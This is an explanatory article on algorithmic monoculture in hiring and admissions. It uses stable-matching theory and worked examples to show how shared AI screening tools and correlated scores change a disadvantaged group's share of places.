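# Shared AI screening tools and group representation in matching markets

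## How applicants are matched to places, and what it means for screeners to agree

Many employers and colleges now score applicants with software before a person reviews them. The software may score résumés, recorded interviews or performance in online games, and recruiters mostly consider the people with high scores. A few vendors sell much of this software, so several employers may score an applicant with the same tool. Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for a market in which many institutions make decisions with the same or similar algorithms. Two fields are relevant to its effect on disadvantaged groups. Matching theory, a branch of economics, studies who gets which job or school place when both sides have preferences. Research on algorithmic fairness compares selection rates between groups.

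Suppose two employers rank the same applicants, each with its own assessment, and both undervalue the members of one group. Both then switch to the same screening tool, which undervalues that group just as much. An applicant rejected by one employer is now more likely to be rejected by the other, which could hurt anyone the tool underrates. However, the employers still have the same number of vacancies to fill, and the people the more popular employer hires no longer compete for the other's places. Whether the group gets more places or fewer depends on both effects, and working it out requires a rule for which applicants go to which employer.

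### Stable matching and deferred acceptance

The usual rule is stable matching, which assigns applicants so that no applicant and institution would both prefer each other to what they got. Gale and Shapley argued in *College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage* (1962, reprinted 2013) that any other assignment gives some applicant and college a reason to undo it. The applicant asks to transfer, the college lets a less-preferred student go to make room, and both the applicant and the college are better off.

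They also gave a procedure, called deferred acceptance, that always produces a stable matching. Every applicant applies to their first choice. Each institution provisionally keeps the applicants it ranks highest, up to its number of places, and rejects the rest, who apply to their next choice. Each institution then compares its new applicants with those it has kept, so someone it kept earlier can still be rejected. This repeats until no rejected applicant has anywhere left to apply, and the provisional acceptances then become final.

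In an invented example, two employers, North and South, have one place each. Cleo and Dev belong to a group whose marks both employers cut by a fifth.

| Applicant | First choice | North's score | South's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | North | 90 | 70 |
| Ben | North | 80 | 60 |
| Cleo | North | 68 (85 before the cut) | 76 (95 before the cut) |
| Dev | South | 48 (60 before the cut) | 72 (90 before the cut) |

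In round one Ana, Ben and Cleo apply to North, which holds Ana and rejects the other two. Dev applies to South, which has no other applicant and holds him. In round two Ben and Cleo apply to South. Cleo's 76 beats Dev's 72 and Ben's 60, so South holds her and rejects Ben and Dev. Dev then applies to North, which rejects him because his 48 is below Ana's 90. The procedure ends with Ana at North and Cleo at South. Cleo would rather work at North, but North prefers Ana and would not replace her with Cleo. The same reasoning proves that the result is stable in general. If an applicant prefers another institution to the one they got, they have already applied there, and it rejected them for people it ranked higher.

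If both employers use North's tool, North still takes Ana, but South now takes Ben, who scores 80 to Cleo's 68, and the undervalued group loses its only place. If both use South's tool instead, North takes Cleo, South takes Dev, who scores 72 to Ana's 70, and the group holds both places. The employers agree perfectly in both cases, but the group's total depends on which tool they share. With only four applicants, the result depends on individual marks, so a general answer needs a larger market.

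### Cutoffs and the large-market limit

An employer's cutoff is the lowest score with which an applicant gets in. In the first run, North's cutoff is 90 and South's is 76. These two numbers are enough to describe the run, because assigning each applicant to their favourite employer among those whose cutoff they reach produces the same matching. Ana reaches only North's cutoff, Cleo reaches only South's, and Ben and Dev reach neither.

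Azevedo and Leshno (2011), in *A Supply and Demand Framework for Two-Sided Matching Markets*, proved that every stable matching has this form, with cutoffs at which demand for each full institution equals its number of places. Demand for an institution is the number of applicants who reach its cutoff and like it best among the institutions open to them. Conversely, any cutoffs that balance demand and places in this way give a stable matching. The published version, Azevedo and Leshno (2016), compares an institution's selectivity to a price. A higher cutoff leaves fewer applicants eligible for a place, just as a higher price leaves fewer buyers able to afford a good.

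In a small market, the cutoffs depend on who happens to apply. If the applicant in Ana's place next year scores 83, North's cutoff drops by seven points. The large-market limit removes this chance variation by letting the number of applicants grow without bound while the number of places per applicant stays constant. The share of applicants above any given score then approaches the probability that an applicant scores above it, just as the share of heads approaches one half over many coin tosses. Because these shares determine the cutoffs, the cutoffs settle too.

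Azevedo and Leshno work through a case with two colleges. Half the students prefer college 1 and half prefer college 2. Scores at each college are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a student's score at one college is unrelated to the score at the other. College 1 has places for a quarter of all students, college 2 for half. Call the cutoffs P₁ and P₂. Among students who prefer college 1, a share 1 − P₁ gets in. Students who prefer college 2 go to college 1 only if they miss the cutoff at college 2 and reach the one at college 1, which happens for a share P₂(1 − P₁). Each kind of student is half the market, so places and demand balance when

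(1 + P₂)(1 − P₁)/2 = 1/4 and (1 + P₁)(1 − P₂)/2 = 1/2.

The only solution is P₁ ≈ 0.640 and P₂ ≈ 0.390. When Azevedo and Leshno drew 1,000 students at random and matched them, the cutoffs were close to these values.

Under fairly general conditions, the large-market limit also has only one stable matching. In a small market there can be several. Gale and Shapley give an example with three people on each side and three stable matchings, of which deferred acceptance with applicants proposing picks the one that is best for every applicant. When there is only one stable matching, a theorist can change how closely the institutions agree and compare the outcomes directly. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (2023) and *Correlation of Rankings in Matching Markets* (2025) both build on the cutoff description for this reason.

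Kumar and Vishnoi (2025) show in *Matchings Under Biased and Correlated Evaluations* that, with two institutions and two equal groups of n applicants, the real cutoffs very probably lie within a constant multiple of √(log n / n) of the limiting cutoffs. Going from 100 applicants per group to 10,000 makes that margin about seven times smaller.

### Bias, correlation and local noise

The bias factor, β, is the number by which a model multiplies the disadvantaged group's scores. It is at most 1, and a β of 1 means no bias. In the table, β is 0.8, which turns Cleo's 85 at North into 68. This is a crude description of prejudice because it lowers the score of everyone in the group by the same proportion. Kumar and Vishnoi also analyze versions where the two institutions have different bias factors, and versions where bias subtracts a fixed number of points.

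Stable matching does not correct such bias, because it uses the scores as the institutions record them. *Wisdom and Foolishness of Noisy Matching Markets* (2024) defines stability in terms of colleges' estimates of students' value, which may be wrong. When both employers use North's tool, Ben's job at South is stable, even though Cleo's score of 85 before the cut is higher than his 80.

The correlation coefficient, ρ, measures how closely two institutions' scores for the same applicants move together, on a scale from −1 to 1. For the four applicants above it is about −0.41, because the applicants North scores highest get rather low scores at South. It becomes 1 when both employers use the same tool. If two employers discount the same group, their scores will usually be somewhat positively correlated across the whole pool, even if they are uncorrelated within each group.

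Local noise is the part of a score that is specific to one institution and independent of the noise at every other institution. If an applicant scores 70 on a common test, North's interviewer adds 4 points and South's subtracts 3, the recorded scores are 74 and 67, and knowing North's adjustment doesn't help predict South's. Kumar and Vishnoi list "AI-based assessments with local noise" among the evaluations their model could describe, but that independence is an assumption. If both interviewers are copies of one AI model, they may both add the same undeserved 4 points for the same answer.

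### Places in the whole market and selection for one job

The representation ratio, R, compares the share of each group that gets a place anywhere, dividing the smaller share by the larger. If 30 of 100 people in one group and 15 of 100 in the other get a place, R is 0.5. R alone doesn't show which group is behind. In the four-person market, it is 0 whether Ana and Ben take both places or Cleo and Dev do. In Kumar and Vishnoi's large-market formula, the disadvantaged group's share is divided by the other group's.

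R is noisy in small markets. In one of Kumar and Vishnoi's simulations, β was 0.9 and the two institutions judged unrelated qualities. R averaged 0.48 (standard deviation 0.16) with 100 applicants per group and 0.44 (standard deviation 0.10) with 250. A single small employer's intake can therefore look much better or worse than the process that produced it.

US employment guidance instead uses the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate at one position divided by the rate of the most selected group at that position. Ratios below 0.8 invite scrutiny under the four-fifths rule. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, count a position as having adverse impact only if the gap is also statistically significant. They judge each position separately because a vendor whose tools recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses could still have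 equal selection rates for men and women across all its clients.

The impact ratio does not measure agreement between employers. Say two employers each pass 50% of one group and 42% of another at the screening stage. An audit of either position would find an impact ratio of 0.84, above the four-fifths threshold, whether the employers decide independently or run the same tool. If their decisions are independent, 75% of the first group and about 66% of the second pass at least one screen, a ratio of 0.88. If they run the same tool, only 50% and 42% do, a ratio of 0.84.

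That drop doesn't settle the question about places, because passing a screen gives an applicant only a chance of a job, and an employer with a vacancy can lower its bar until someone fills it. The arithmetic above holds the pass rates fixed, so agreement increases the number of people both employers reject. But in a stable matching with more applicants than places, the number of people hired is fixed, so agreement can change only who is hired.

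### What two employers can have in common

"The same AI tool" can refer to quite different arrangements. In the simplest, two employers run the same model, and an applicant whose inputs have not changed gets the same score from both. Bommasani and colleagues found 42 such models in the records of pymetrics, a vendor that assesses applicants through online games.

More often pymetrics built a separate model for each client. It trained the model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from those of random profiles in its database. The models differed but used largely the same measurements, because twelve of the games were common to every position and the company reused an applicant's stored results for 330 days. One poor session could therefore count against an applicant at several employers whose models had nothing else in common.

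Products from competing vendors can also be built on the same base model, a large general-purpose system that developers adapt to particular jobs. Two résumé screeners with different names, prices and instructions might then make related mistakes, and neither employer would have reason to suspect it. Bommasani and colleagues list base models, training data and model architecture among the "shared components" that can make outcomes correlated across companies. Kathleen Creel, who co-wrote the study, told Smith in *Q&A* (2026) that this weaker kind of monoculture, with algorithms built in similar ways from similar data, is more typical.

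Bommasani and colleagues write that over 90% of US employers screen or rank applicants with algorithms, citing *Hidden Workers*, a report by Fuller, Raman and colleagues from Harvard Business School and Accenture. ITPro's *Automated hiring systems are rejecting qualified candidates* gives the survey results behind that number as 94% for middle-skill candidates and 92% for high-skill ones. These figures cover any automated filter or ranking, including a simple rule that rejects people with a gap in employment, so they don't show how many employers share a vendor. The client list of one vendor, HireVue, is better evidence of sharing. According to Bommasani and colleagues, more than 60 of the Fortune 100 companies and eight of the ten largest US federal agencies were using its algorithms by May 2023.

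Even a vendor's client list overstates how many employers share a score. Workday, which sells personnel software to more than 11,500 organisations, is defending a lawsuit over its AI screening features. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that the company told the court in November 2026 that two different companies built the three disputed features on different data, and that each customer switches them on and configures them. Workday counted 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and nearly 500 that had not. It has an interest in making its screening look fragmented, and the court has made no finding on these points, but it is plausible that fewer employers use a vendor's scores than buy its software. Nobody has published a count of how many employers run the same model, or products built on the same base model.

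### Where stable matching is literal

In some markets, applicants and institutions submit ranked lists, and a central office runs deferred acceptance on a computer to assign places. *Deferred Acceptance Algorithms* reports that the procedure underlies a number of labour-market clearinghouses around the world and the school choice systems of Boston and New York City. The best-known such labour market is the US residency match, which places new doctors in hospital training programmes. Azevedo and Leshno put it at about 30,000 doctors a year in 2011, and the two cities' school matches at over 100,000 students.

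Ordinary hiring has no central office. Employers advertise at different times, offers expire, and a rejected applicant may never apply to the employer that would have taken them. Firms also seldom dismiss a new hire because a better candidate applies later, whereas institutions in deferred acceptance drop provisionally accepted applicants when better ones apply in a later round. A stable matching therefore only approximates the outcome of hiring. The approximation is likely to be closest where applicants apply widely and many employers recruit at the same time, as with graduate jobs.

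## A model of two institutions with biased and partly correlated scores

Kumar and Vishnoi model two institutions that undervalue the same group. One parameter sets how closely the institutions' scores agree, and Kumar and Vishnoi calculate how many members of each group get a place at each level of agreement. In the main version of the model, closer agreement never lowers the disadvantaged group's representation ratio and can more than double it.

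### How the institutions score applicants

The market has two groups of equal size, an advantaged group 1 and a disadvantaged group 2. Each applicant has two attributes, such as subject knowledge and skill with people. Each attribute is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and knowing one doesn't help predict the other. The attributes have the same distribution in both groups, so any gap in outcomes between the groups comes from bias.

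Institution 1 scores applicants on the first attribute alone. Institution 2 uses a weighted average:

score at Institution 2 = γ × first attribute + (1 − γ) × second attribute.

The institutions judge unrelated qualities when the alignment weight γ is 0 and use the same score when it is 1. Both then multiply the scores of group 2 by the bias factor β.

If γ is 0.4 and β is 0.85, a group 1 applicant with attributes of 0.9 and 0.6 scores 0.9 at Institution 1 and 0.72 at Institution 2. A group 2 applicant with the same attributes scores 0.765 and 0.612.

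This model of prejudice comes from Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (2018), which studies a committee choosing finalists for a job. The committee divides one group's scores by a number greater than 1, which is equivalent to multiplying them by a number below 1. Kleinberg and Raghavan considered this a reasonable approximation of experimental results on how people rate candidates.

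Each institution's number of places is c times the size of one group. If each group has 1,000 members and c is 0.2, each institution has 200 places, so 400 of the 2,000 applicants get a place. In the main version of the model, everyone prefers Institution 1, as applicants might when one institution is much more prestigious. In the stable matching, Institution 1 then takes the applicants it scores highest, and Institution 2 takes the applicants it scores highest among the rest.

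### The first cutoff

Let s₁ be the cutoff at Institution 1. A share 1 − s₁ of group 1 reaches it. Members of group 2 reach it only if β times their first attribute is at least s₁, so they need a first attribute of at least s₁/β, and a share 1 − s₁/β has one. The two shares must add up to the number of places:

(1 − s₁) + (1 − s₁/β) = c, so s₁ = (2 − c)/(1 + 1/β).

In Kumar and Vishnoi's example, β is 0.85 and c is 0.2, which puts the cutoff at 0.827. Members of group 2 need a first attribute of 0.973 to reach it. With 1,000 people in each group, Institution 1 takes 173 from group 1 and 27 from group 2.

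The alignment weight doesn't appear in this formula because Institution 1 ignores the second attribute and gets first pick of the applicants. Closer agreement can therefore change representation only by changing whom Institution 2 admits.

The formula holds only if someone in group 2 can reach the cutoff, which requires β to be at least 1 − c. If c is 0.2, any discount larger than 20% shuts group 2 out of Institution 1. The main results assume that β is at least 1 − c and that c is below 1/2. In a selective market where each institution has places for only 5% of a group, they therefore cover only discounts of up to 5%.

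### The second cutoff

The second cutoff, s₂, is easiest to find with a picture. Draw each member of group 1 as a point in a square, with the first attribute on the horizontal axis and the second on the vertical axis. Institution 1 takes everyone to the right of s₁. This leaves a rectangle of width s₁ and height 1. Institution 2 takes the people in that rectangle who lie above the line

γ × (first attribute) + (1 − γ) × (second attribute) = s₂.

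The points are spread evenly, so the share of group 1 that Institution 2 admits equals the area of the part of the rectangle above the line. The line is horizontal when γ is 0, gets steeper as γ rises, and is vertical when γ is 1. It can cross the rectangle in four ways, each with its own formula for the area.

| Sides the line crosses | Shape of the admitted region | Area |
|---|---|---|
| Left and right | A four-sided region along the top | s₁ − s₁(2s₂ − γs₁)/(2(1 − γ)) |
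| Top and right | A triangle in the top right corner | (1 − γ − s₂ + γs₁)²/(2γ(1 − γ)) |
| Top and bottom | A four-sided region along the right | s₁ − s₂/γ + (1 − γ)/(2γ) |
| Left and bottom | Everything except a triangle in the bottom left corner | s₁ − s₂²/(2γ(1 − γ)) |

For group 2, the same formulas apply after dividing both cutoffs by β. Its rectangle is wider because Institution 1 rejects more of its members. Its line is also higher because its members need better attributes to get the same score.

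The second cutoff is the value of s₂ at which the two groups' areas add up to c. When γ is 1, Institution 2 simply takes the next-highest scorers after those Institution 1 has taken, and s₂ = 2(1 − c)/(1 + 1/β), or 0.735 in the example. When γ is 0, the line is flat and the condition becomes

s₁(1 − s₂) + (s₁/β)(1 − s₂/β) = c,

which gives a cutoff of 0.811. In between, s₂ solves a linear or a quadratic equation, depending on how the line crosses each rectangle.

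Each group has four possible crossings, which gives sixteen combinations. Kumar and Vishnoi prove that only four of these occur under their main assumptions, always in the same order as γ rises. The line never crosses both the left and bottom sides, because Institution 2 would then admit more people than it has places for.

### What changes at the three thresholds

The combinations change at three values of γ, called γ₁, γ₂ and γ₃. Each marks a change in what an applicant needs to get into Institution 2.

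Below γ₁, the line crosses the left and right sides in both groups. People on the left side have a first attribute of 0, and some of them are above the line. A strong enough second attribute therefore gets anyone in, whichever group they belong to.

At γ₁, this stops being true for group 2. Its line now meets the top of the rectangle, so a member whose first attribute is 0 can't get in even with a perfect second attribute. Members of group 1 can still get in on the second attribute alone until γ reaches γ₂. From γ₂ on, applicants from both groups need a first attribute above 0.

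At γ₃, the line passes through the bottom right corner of both rectangles. Above this value, applicants who narrowly miss the cutoff at Institution 1 get into Institution 2 even if their second attribute is 0. γ₃ is the same for both groups because applicants who narrowly miss the first cutoff have the same recorded score at Institution 1, s₁, regardless of group.

The formula for γ₃ follows from the picture. When the line passes through the bottom right corner, the admitted region in each group is a triangle with height 1 and width (1 − γ)/γ. The two triangles together have an area of (1 − γ)/γ. Setting this equal to c gives

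γ₃ = 1/(1 + c).

The other two thresholds depend on the bias as well. Write x for γ/(1 − γ). At γ₁,

x = 2[s₁(β + 1/β) − 2(1 − c)] / [s₁²(1 + 1/β²)].

At γ₂, x is the larger solution of

½s₁²(1 + 1/β²)x² + (s₁/β − s₁/β² − c)x + ½(1 − 1/β)² = 0.

In the example, γ₁ is about 0.085, γ₂ is about 0.290 and γ₃ is about 0.833. As bias decreases, γ₁ rises and γ₂ falls. When β is 1, the two groups face the same line, so γ₁ and γ₂ are equal, at about 0.198 if c is 0.2.

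### The formula for the representation ratio

Let a be the share of group 2 that Institution 2 admits. Adding the share that gets into Institution 1 gives 1 − s₁/β + a for the whole group. Group 1 gets the other c − a places at Institution 2, which brings its share to 1 − s₁ + c − a. The representation ratio is therefore

R = (1 − s₁/β + a)/(1 − s₁ + c − a).

Only a depends on the alignment weight. Working it out for each combination of crossings gives a formula in four pieces.

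| Alignment weight | Representation ratio |
|---|---|
| 0 to γ₁ | R = (β² − 1 + 2c)/(1 − β² + 2cβ²) |
| γ₁ to γ₂ | The formula above, with a = γΔ²/(2(1 − γ)) |
| γ₂ to γ₃ | The formula above, with a = (1 − γ)θ²/(2γ) |
| γ₃ to 1 | R = (4cγ − (1 − β)(1 + γ))/(4βcγ + (1 − β)(1 + γ)) |

The two extra symbols stand for

Δ = −βs₁ + √[s₁²(1 + β²) − 2(1 − γ)((1 − β)s₁ − c)/γ]

and

θ = (−β(1 − β) + √[2cγ(1 + β²)/(1 − γ) − (1 − β)²])/(1 + β²).

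The first piece does not contain γ, so R is flat up to γ₁. In this range the line crosses the left and right sides of both rectangles, and the area above it depends only on its height halfway across. Tilting the line around that midpoint adds as many admitted people on one side as it removes on the other. The midpoint for group 2 is always 1/β times as high as the midpoint for group 1, so only one pair of heights fills Institution 2 exactly. A small increase in γ therefore changes which members of each group get in, but not how many.

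In the two middle pieces, the members of group 2 whom Institution 2 admits form a triangle of width Δ and height θ in the top right corner. The pieces differ because the admitted region for group 1 is a four-sided shape below γ₂ and a triangle above it.

In the last piece, the first attribute dominates, so applicants who come close to the first cutoff get into Institution 2 whatever their second attribute. The second attribute matters only for those somewhat further below it. R keeps rising until the two institutions use the same score.

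### More agreement never lowers the ratio

Kumar and Vishnoi prove that R never falls as γ rises, provided c is below 1/2 and β is at least 1 − c. They show that the share of group 2 that gets a place stays constant in the first piece and increases in each of the other three. R also never falls as β rises, so less bias does not hurt group 2 at any level of agreement.

Institution 2's cutoff first falls and then rises as γ increases, so the result for γ isn't obvious from the cutoffs. In the example, the cutoff drops from 0.811 at γ = 0 to about 0.663 near γ = 0.62, then rises to 0.735 at γ = 1. It falls because few people are excellent at two unrelated attributes. Their averages tend to be close to the middle, and Institution 2 has to accept lower scores to fill its places. As γ approaches 1, the score again depends mostly on one attribute, and high scores become more common. For a given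 score, a lower cutoff makes it easier for both groups to qualify, so changes in the cutoff don't show which group gains.

The guarantee can fail when the bias is strong enough to keep group 2 out of Institution 1. For example, when c is 0.2 and β is between 0.75 and 0.8, R falls at first as γ rises from 0.

These results describe the large-market limit, but R also tended to rise with γ when Kumar and Vishnoi simulated smaller markets. With 250 applicants per group, β at 0.9 and c at 0.2, the average R rose from 0.44 at γ = 0 to 0.56 at γ = 0.5 and 0.63 at γ = 1, compared with 0.41, 0.54 and 0.65 from the formula. The trend was less regular with 100 applicants per group.

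### The example at three levels of agreement

The example keeps β at 0.85 and c at 0.2. A few of Kumar and Vishnoi's intermediate figures are slightly off, such as 0.8276 for the first cutoff, but their final ratios are correct.

When γ is 0, the first piece of the formula applies. β² is 0.7225, so

R = (0.7225 − 1 + 0.4)/(1 − 0.7225 + 0.289) = 0.1225/0.5665 ≈ 0.216.

When γ is 0.4, it lies between γ₂ and γ₃, so the third piece applies:

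1. The height of the triangle for group 2, θ, is about 0.310.
2. The area of the triangle is 0.6 × θ²/0.8, or about 0.072. This is the share of group 2 that gets into Institution 2.
3. Another 0.027 of group 2 gets into Institution 1, which makes 0.099 in total.
4. The two groups' shares must add up to 0.4, so group 1 has 0.301.
5. R is 0.099/0.301, or about 0.329.

When γ is 1, the last piece gives

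R = (0.8 − 0.3)/(0.68 + 0.3) = 0.5/0.98 ≈ 0.510.

The table converts these shares into people, with 1,000 applicants in each group and 200 places at each institution.

| | γ = 0 | γ = 0.4 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff at Institution 2 | 0.811 | 0.683 | 0.735 |
| Group 1 at Institution 1 | 173 | 173 | 173 |
| Group 2 at Institution 1 | 27 | 27 | 27 |
| Group 1 at Institution 2 | 156 | 128 | 92 |
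| Group 2 at Institution 2 | 44 | 72 | 108 |
| Group 1 in total | 329 | 301 | 265 |
| Group 2 in total | 71 | 99 | 135 |
| Representation ratio | 0.216 | 0.329 | 0.510 |

Both institutions discount group 2 by 15% in every column. But when they use the same score, Institution 2 admits more people from group 2 than from group 1, because Institution 1 has already taken the members of group 1 who would have scored highest at Institution 2.

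Not every member of group 2 shares in the group's gain. The applicant with attributes of 0.9 and 0.6 would get no place as a member of group 2 when γ is 0 or 0.4, but scores 0.765 at Institution 2 and gets in when γ is 1. A member of group 2 with attributes of 0.6 and 0.97 scores about 0.82 at Institution 2 and gets a place when γ is 0, but scores only 0.51 there and gets no place when γ is 1.

Even with full agreement, group 2 gets places at about half the rate of group 1. The normalised representation ratio, N, can obscure this gap. It is R divided by the highest R that any alignment weight allows at the same bias. It rises from 0.42 at γ = 0 to 0.64 at γ = 0.4 and 1 at γ = 1, but a value of 1 means only that more agreement can't improve R any further.

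### The earlier model with one score for everyone

Celis, Kumar and colleagues (2024) had already studied the case where γ is 1, in *Centralized Selection with Preferences in the Presence of Biases*. In their model, a central body gives each applicant one score, and any number of institutions use it. The paper cites India's engineering entrance exam and China's university entrance exam, the gaokao, as examples.

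With one score, there is only one stable matching. The central body finds it by going down the list from the highest score and giving each applicant their favourite institution that still has room. If there are K places in total, the K highest scorers get them, and preferences affect only which institution each of them goes to.

With two equal groups and K counted as a multiple of one group's size, the formula of Celis and colleagues becomes

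R = (K − (1 − β))/(Kβ + (1 − β)),

or 0 if the numerator is negative. In the two-institution model K is 2c, and the result is then identical to the formula of Kumar and Vishnoi at γ = 1.

Kumar and Vishnoi summarise the earlier finding as a ratio that "scales linearly with β". That is exact only when K is 1, meaning there are places for half of all applicants. R then equals β, so a 15% discount lowers it to 0.85. When places are scarcer, the same discount lowers R much more. With K at 0.4, as in the example, a 15% discount lowers R to 0.51, a 20% discount lowers it to 0.38, and a 40% discount leaves group 2 with no places.

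The institutions may hardly notice the bias. Celis and colleagues also compare the true value of the selected applicants with that of the best possible selection. With K at 1 and β at 0.85, their formula gives a loss of about 0.2%. The loss is small because most of the applicants who lose places to bias, and most of those who replace them, are close to the cutoff.

Celis and colleagues measure who gets a first choice separately from who gets a place, by comparing the shares of each group admitted to their favourite institution. In the two-institution example, everyone's favourite is Institution 1, which takes 27 people from group 2 and 173 from group 1 at every alignment weight, a ratio of 0.16. Closer agreement gives group 2 more places, but the extra places are all at Institution 2, which applicants like less.

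### What the alignment weight measures

In this model, the second attribute is part of an applicant's true value to Institution 2, so the only error is the discount on group 2. If β is 1, both institutions judge everyone correctly, but they rank applicants differently whenever γ is below 1 because they value different things.

Disagreement can also come from local noise, when two employers want the same skill but measure it with different, imperfect tools. Using the same tool removes that disagreement without changing what either employer wants.

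The formula for R can also describe this situation if the second attribute stands for local noise instead of merit, because R depends only on who gets a place. The noise would have to be spread evenly over the same range as real ability, and Institution 2 would also have to discount it for group 2. At γ = 0, Institution 2 would be choosing by a lottery in which group 2 has worse odds.

The same value of γ can therefore describe two different markets. Suppose one hospital selects doctors on medical knowledge, and another also considers how they treat patients. If the second hospital adopts the first one's test, γ rises to 1 and the second hospital stops selecting for something it values. Suppose instead that both hospitals care only about medical knowledge, but the second one adds an interview that measures nothing useful. If it adopts the first one's test, γ rises by the same amount and its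 choices improve. The model gives the same increase in R in both cases.

A shared tool can also make mistakes, but the model treats the first attribute as exact, so it has no separate parameter for errors that both institutions take from the same source. If the first attribute is a test result that combines ability with mistakes, a higher γ means that Institution 2 gives more weight to both. If two employers' scores agree closely, you can't tell from that alone how much of the agreement comes from wanting the same qualities and how much from making the same mistakes.

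## Models in which agreement hurts a group, and the dispute over exclusion

In Kumar and Vishnoi's model, the disadvantaged group gains when institutions agree more closely about everyone. But institutions can also agree more closely about one group than another, which is called differential correlation. The group they agree about more closely then gets fewer places, even if no institution undervalues it. A separate dispute, mostly among philosophers and computer scientists, is about whether a shared tool shuts the same people out of the whole market.

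### Fair rankings that leave one group behind

*Correlation of Rankings in Matching Markets*, by Castera, Loiseau and Pradelski, models colleges that score students from several groups. It uses a copula, a function that sets how strongly a student's scores at different colleges are correlated without changing how often each college gives each score. Castera and colleagues can therefore raise the correlation for one group while keeping every college's ranking fair, meaning that each group's share of every level of the ranking equals its share of the applicant pool. They assume that there are more students than places, that every student prefers any college to none, and that, within each group, preferences are unrelated to scores.

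Their main real-world example is sibling priority in Chile's school match. A child with a sibling at one school gets a higher score there but not elsewhere, which lowers the correlation between schools' scores. In 2023, 21.3% of economically disadvantaged students had this priority, compared with 15.6% of the others. AI tools could create a similar difference if their data are more informative about one group. So could two employers that share a tool but let their own staff reassess anyone with a referral. A group with few referrals would then get more similar scores from the two employers than a group with many.

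Suppose two groups have 1,000 members each, two colleges have 200 places each, and half of each group prefers each college. At both colleges, every score between 0 and 1 is equally likely in both groups. A member of group 1 gets two unrelated scores, while a member of group 2 gets the same score twice. The colleges are symmetric, so they have the same cutoff, P. A member of group 1 misses both cutoffs with probability P², so a share 1 − P² gets a place. A member of group 2 who misses one cutoff also misses the other, so only a share 1 − P does. The 400 places equal 0.4 times the size of one group, so

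(1 − P²) + (1 − P) = 0.4,

which gives a cutoff of about 0.860. The shares with a place are 0.26 in group 1 and 0.14 in group 2, or 260 and 140 people, and R is 0.54.

An audit of either college's scores would find no gap between the groups, since 14% of each reaches the cutoff. But among people whose favourite college rejects them, the other college accepts 14% of those from group 1 and none of those from group 2.

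Castera and colleagues prove that this happens more generally. When colleges agree more closely about one group, a larger share of that group goes without a place and a smaller share of every other group does. If the cutoffs stayed the same, fewer members of that group would meet at least one of them, and some places would stay empty. The cutoffs therefore fall until the colleges are full. The other groups' scores haven't changed, so more of their members get in. Because the number of places is fixed, fewer members of the group with the closer agreement do.

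A student gets into their first-choice college if they reach its cutoff, whatever their score elsewhere. Two groups with the same distribution of scores at that college therefore have the same chance of getting in, even if the correlation between colleges' scores differs between the groups. Closer agreement between colleges about either group lowers the cutoffs, so more students in both groups get their first choice. Castera and colleagues measure efficiency by the share of students who get their first choice.

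| Each student's scores at the two colleges | Cutoff | Group 1 with a place | Group 2 with a place | First choices in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated in both groups | 0.894 | 200 | 200 | 211 |
| Unrelated in group 1, identical in group 2 | 0.860 | 260 | 140 | 280 |
| Identical in both groups | 0.800 | 200 | 200 | 400 |

Between the top two rows, group 2 loses 60 places, but the number of its members who get their first choice rises from 106 to 140. A match can therefore become both more efficient and more unequal. Efficiency and inequality don't always rise together, because different pairs of correlations can produce the same number of first choices with a larger or smaller gap between the groups.

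The proofs require every cutoff to fall as agreement rises. Castera and colleagues show that this always happens with two colleges, or with any number if the colleges are the same size and students' preferences are evenly spread. In other markets, a cutoff can rise. This happened at high correlations in 38 of the 324 three-college markets they simulated, where one college had many more places and much less demand than the others. The rise was tiny compared with the overall fall, so these exceptions don't much weaken the result.

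### Why the two results are compatible

Kumar and Vishnoi raise agreement about both groups together, while Castera and colleagues can raise it for one group at a time. Discounting group 2's scores by 15% in the two-college market shows how both results can hold.

| Scores in group 1 | Scores in group 2 | Group 1 with a place | Group 2 with a place | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | Unrelated | 329 | 71 | 0.22 |
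| Unrelated | Identical | 349 | 51 | 0.15 |
| Identical | Unrelated | 227 | 173 | 0.76 |
| Identical | Identical | 265 | 135 | 0.51 |

The top and bottom rows give the same totals as Kumar and Vishnoi's model with no alignment and full alignment, respectively. Compared with the top row, group 2 loses 20 places when agreement is closer about group 2 alone and gains 102 when it is closer about group 1 alone. When agreement is closer about both groups, group 2 gains 64 places.

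So even under common bias, the disadvantaged group benefits from closer agreement about the advantaged group's members, not about its own. Closer agreement takes away the advantaged group's second chances, which were more likely to succeed. In the top row, the second college accepts 18% of the group 1 members whom the first college rejects, but less than 4% of the group 2 members.

A difference in agreement can also offset bias. Castera and colleagues prove that if one group has better scores at every college, a high enough correlation for that group can cancel its advantage, though in some markets even the highest possible correlation is not enough. In this market, if scores were identical across colleges for group 1 and unrelated for group 2, the difference would exactly cancel a discount of about 10.6%. With the 15% discount, group 2 stays behind in every row.

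A shared tool can therefore raise or lower a group's representation. If it makes employers agree equally about everyone, a group they all undervalue tends to gain places. If it mainly makes them agree about the disadvantaged group, that group loses places, and an employer that checks only its own scores will not notice.

### When the shared score contains mistakes

So far, the scores have been biased but otherwise accurate about ability. Research on algorithmic monoculture began with errors other than bias. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, considered two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can use its own recruiter or a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The recruiters make independent mistakes. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked person still available.

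Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that two firms can both rationally choose the same algorithm even though they would make better hires on average if both kept their recruiters. When both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second gets the candidate the algorithm ranked second, whereas its own recruiter would give it a fresh opinion of the remaining candidates. A firm that switches to the algorithm is also more likely to take a strong candidate before its rival can, and it has no reason to consider the rival's loss. The proof holds for any level of recruiter accuracy, provided the algorithm is only somewhat more accurate and the errors meet two conditions that some standard models of noisy rankings satisfy.

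Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2025), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, prove a limit on the loss. When firms choose their own sources of advice, the people they hire are worth in total at least half as much as those hired under the best combination of choices. The guarantee assumes that each source is at least as likely to rank any two candidates correctly as incorrectly, and it weakens when systematic bias breaks that assumption.

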